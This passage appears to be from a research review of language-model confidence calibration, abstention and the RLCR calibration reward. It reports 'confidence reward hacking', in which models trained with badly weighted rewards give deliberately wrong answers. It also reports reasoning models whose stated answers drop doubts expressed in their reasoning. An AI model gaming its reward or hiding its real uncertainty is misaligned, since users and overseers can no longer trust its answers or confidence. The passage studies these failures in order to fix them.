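The 2026 evidence therefore comes mostly from smaller models with public weights. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On MMLU, average accuracy rose from 68.1% to 71.8%, but calibration worsened, with the average ECE of the letter probabilities rising from 0.062 to 0.193. Putting the questions in the usual chat format raised it further, to 0.220. The increase varied widely by model. ECE rose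 from 0.057 to 0.109 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.062 to 0.421 for Gemma 3 4B. Instruction tuning includes imitation of example answers as well as preference training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the increase came from human feedback.

They also tested whether a model's confidence depends on who seems to have given the answer. They showed each model a question and one of the four options, either as its own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. On average, the models gave percentages 18 points higher when the answer appeared as their own. The gap was 27 points when they had to choose from phrases between "very low" and "very high". GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, was also more confident in answers presented as its own, by 11 points for percentages and 22 for phrases.

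This suggests that a simple fix is to present the model's answer as the user's when asking for its confidence. But the multiple-choice test makes this fix look especially good. The researchers asked about all four options, so exactly a quarter of the answers were right, and the models' confidence in the four options added up to between 135% and 315%, depending on the method and on who seemed to have answered. Any change that lowered confidence in all the answers would have improved the ECE. The effect was smaller when models answered open-ended questions. On the open-ended version of MMLU, stated percentages were 16.5 points higher when the answer was presented as the model's own.

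Models can also fail to abstain when they should. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected over 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright. In one, a dog owner asks how much of a drug to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The models they tested are now old, but they included Tülu 3, an openly documented model, at successive stages of its training. Imitation and preference tuning mostly made it better at abstaining, except when a question lacked necessary context. The last stage, training with verifiable rewards, made it worse at abstaining.

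That is what the guessing argument predicts, since the last stage rewarded correct answers. Two reasoning models also abstained 24% less on average than the models their developers had built them from, even on mathematics and science. Their written reasoning often expressed doubts that were missing from the final answer. (The judge that decided whether an answer counted as an abstention was itself a small language model, which agreed with human labels 88% of the time.)

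### Paying for accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues change the reward so that the model earns more for reporting its confidence accurately. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model reasons, answers, analyses its own uncertainty and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the squared error used in the Brier score.

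Consider a model that is right 70% of the time on some kind of question. If it states 0.7, a right answer earns 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 and a wrong one −0.49, for an average of 0.49. If it states 1.0, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, for an average of 0.40. Understating its confidence also costs it reward, and stating 0.5 earns 0.45. For any true probability p, the average works out as

p² − (q − p)²

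The second part is smallest when q equals p, so an honest report earns the most. That leaves p², which grows with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

This reward is closely related to the penalty for guessing. A quiz could draw a threshold t at random after the model states its confidence q. If q is above t, the answer counts, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. If q is below t, the answer counts as an abstention. A theorem in Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, implies that the average score equals the RLCR reward if the probability density of t is proportional to 1 − t. If a model overstates its confidence, its answers also count at some thresholds above its true chance of being right, where abstaining would score better on average.

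Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model often had to answer without enough information. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other datasets covering general knowledge, science, common sense and mathematics. The classifier in the table is a second language model trained to predict whether the first one's answers are right.

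| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR barely reduced accuracy on HotpotQA and nearly eliminated calibration error. The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward seems to have output a confidence of about 100% every time. A model that does this and is right 63% of the time has an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.5, the figures Damani and colleagues report. The trained model's ECE was lower than the base model's only because it got more answers right.

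The base model's ECE of 0.53, measured from stated confidence, also shows why the choice of signal matters. The base models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested averaged 0.062 on MMLU, but that was measured from the probabilities the models gave to the answer letters.

In a second experiment, with 15,000 mathematics problems, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 and was about as accurate as the right-or-wrong reward (72.7% against 72.9%). The classifier did as well as RLCR on ECE and was better at separating right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67), but it requires a second large model in training and in use.

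The improvement came mainly from the reward. Asking the HotpotQA model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the RLCR model was stopped from writing its analysis, its ECE was still 0.09, and its answers were less than half as long.

### When a calibration reward teaches deliberate mistakes

Rewarding calibration alone could teach a model to give wrong answers. A model that is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence has an average squared error of 0.21. It could reduce this to zero by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. The point for correctness has to be worth more than this reduction in error.

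Under RLCR, a right answer never earns less than a wrong one given with the same confidence. At a stated confidence of 10%, for example, a right answer earns 0.19 and a wrong one earns −0.01. The squared error is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that stating the true probability gives the best average score. Another proper scoring rule uses the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If that rule replaced the squared error, a right answer at 10% confidence would earn 1 + ln 0.1, or −1.30, and a wrong one would earn ln 0.9, or −0.11, so the model would do better by being wrong.

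The difference is that squared error can't exceed 1, while the logarithmic penalty has no limit. However large the fixed reward for correctness, the logarithmic penalty for a right answer outweighs it if the model's stated confidence is low enough. Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper scoring rule preserves the incentive to answer correctly if the correctness reward is large enough.

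In July 2026, Tan and colleagues trained small Qwen and Gemma models with a range of reward schemes and showed that the size of the reward for correctness matters in practice. When they used the squared error or the logarithmic rule with no correctness reward, accuracy fell almost to zero. They also tried RLCR with double weight on the squared error. Under this scheme, an honest model that is right 40% of the time earns −0.08 on average and would earn more by answering wrongly on purpose. Compared with a right-or-wrong reward, it lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. Accuracy fell to almost nothing on DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, but barely changed on the easier BigMath.

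Tan and colleagues call this *confidence reward hacking*, but some of it may be desirable. Their models sometimes replied "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which their scoring counts as wrong. A developer who wants the model to abstain below 50% confidence would welcome that response to hard questions. The collapse on DeepMath is a clearer failure, because the same model could solve about half of the easier problems there when it attempted them.

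They also designed schemes that treat overconfidence and underconfidence differently. RLCR penalises both equally, so a model that is right 70% of the time loses an average of 0.04 in reward whether it states 90% or 50% instead of 70%. Another scheme, near the end of the range that favours underconfidence, gives a reward of q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. Stating 70% still earns the most on average, but stating 90% now loses 0.13 and stating 50% only 0.05. The plain right-or-wrong reward is at the other end and doesn't penalise overconfidence at all.

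The trained models mostly behaved as predicted. The right-or-wrong reward produced the most overconfidence, and models were less overconfident under schemes that penalised it more. The exception was Qwen 3 4B on DeepMath, where many answers were in the wrong format. A developer of a medical assistant might choose a scheme that errs towards caution, but the logarithmic one lowered accuracy on DeepMath. Qwen 2.5 3B solved only 33% of the easier problems with it, compared with 53% under the right-or-wrong reward, even though in theory the scheme gives the model no incentive to answer wrongly.

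### When nobody knows which answers are right

All these rewards require someone or something to decide whether each answer is correct. If that check is unreliable, the model's confidence will be too. If a model is right 70% of the time but the checker rejects one in ten of its right answers, the model will learn to state 63% confidence.

Human preferences usually don't supply this information, because a rater who prefers A to B may think that both are wrong. A developer could ask raters to approve or reject single answers and use their verdicts in the RLCR formula, but the model would then learn to predict approval. If the model were right half the time, and raters approved 90% of its right answers and 65% of its wrong ones, it would learn to state about 78% confidence, which is its approval rate, instead of 50%.

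Trainers can reward abstention without knowing the right answer by withholding the evidence needed to answer. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, started with 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with a passage that supports the answer. In half of their test cases, they replaced that passage and others on the same topic with unrelated ones. Four language models then tried to answer from the passages provided. When the supporting passage was missing, an abstention ranked above any attempt to answer. When it was present, a judge model compared the answers with the passages and a reference answer. This produced 1,220 preference pairs without human raters.

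Models tuned on pairs like these picked the preferred answer up to 25.6 percentage points more often, and the best version also used preference pairs from other subjects. Abstentions tend to be short and the usual scoring method favours short text, so Franzone and colleagues had to balance the lengths of the answers before training worked well. Their tests measure whether a model scores the better of two answers higher, so they don't show that a chatbot trained with these scores would abstain when it should. The method teaches a model to notice missing evidence, but it can't teach the model how often it misreads evidence that is there.

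According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, another approach, by Luo and colleagues (2025), corrects a model's confidence after post-training by using its better-calibrated probabilities from before post-training, and needs no answer key. Kirichenko and colleagues made models abstain more often by listing in the prompt the situations in which they shouldn't answer, though they doubt that this helps models estimate their own uncertainty.

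### Do the gains carry over to unfamiliar tasks?

RLCR's better calibration carries over partly to unfamiliar tasks. When the model was trained on HotpotQA and tested on six other datasets, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.21. That was less than half the ECE with the right-or-wrong reward, but seven times RLCR's ECE on HotpotQA. After training on mathematics, RLCR's ECE was 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on other subjects. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that these errors are still high. On unfamiliar tasks, the model could also state high confidence in several answers to the same question, though only one could be right.

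The HotpotQA model's ranking of its answers by confidence transferred better than the confidence scores themselves, with an AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the other datasets. A developer with some checked answers for a new task could therefore keep the ranking and adjust the scores. The mathematics model's ranking transferred less well, with AUROC falling from 0.67 to 0.60. Using 500 worked examples to improve its uncertainty analyses lowered its ECE on other subjects to 0.18, but its accuracy there fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. These results are for one 7-billion-weight model, and nobody has published comparable figures for the leading models.

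### Is calibration a form of self-knowledge?

A model can be well calibrated without understanding its own workings. It could learn that it usually gets questions about obscure people wrong, or that an answer is doubtful when a relevant paragraph is missing, and adjust its confidence accordingly. An outsider could learn the same rules. On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues' classifier, which read only the question and another model's reasoning and answer, separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the RLCR model did for its own answers (0.66 against 0.69).

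A badly calibrated model may still have information about how likely it is to be right. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model's internal activity carries signals about whether its answers are accurate. Kirichenko and colleagues examined reasoning that contained doubts the final answer left out. In such cases, the model may have had usable information about its uncertainty that its training never rewarded it for reporting.

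The ownership effect is stronger evidence that stated confidence isn't a direct reading of an inner estimate, because that confidence changes when the same answer appears under a different name. However, the RLCR model did better than the classifier on unfamiliar datasets (0.68 against 0.58). Damani and colleagues suggest that it may benefit from using the same internal representations to answer and to judge the answer, but the advantage could also come from its written analysis or the way its training adapted as it improved. A stricter test would give a second model the same training, question and written analysis, and check whether the first model still predicts its own mistakes better than the second does.
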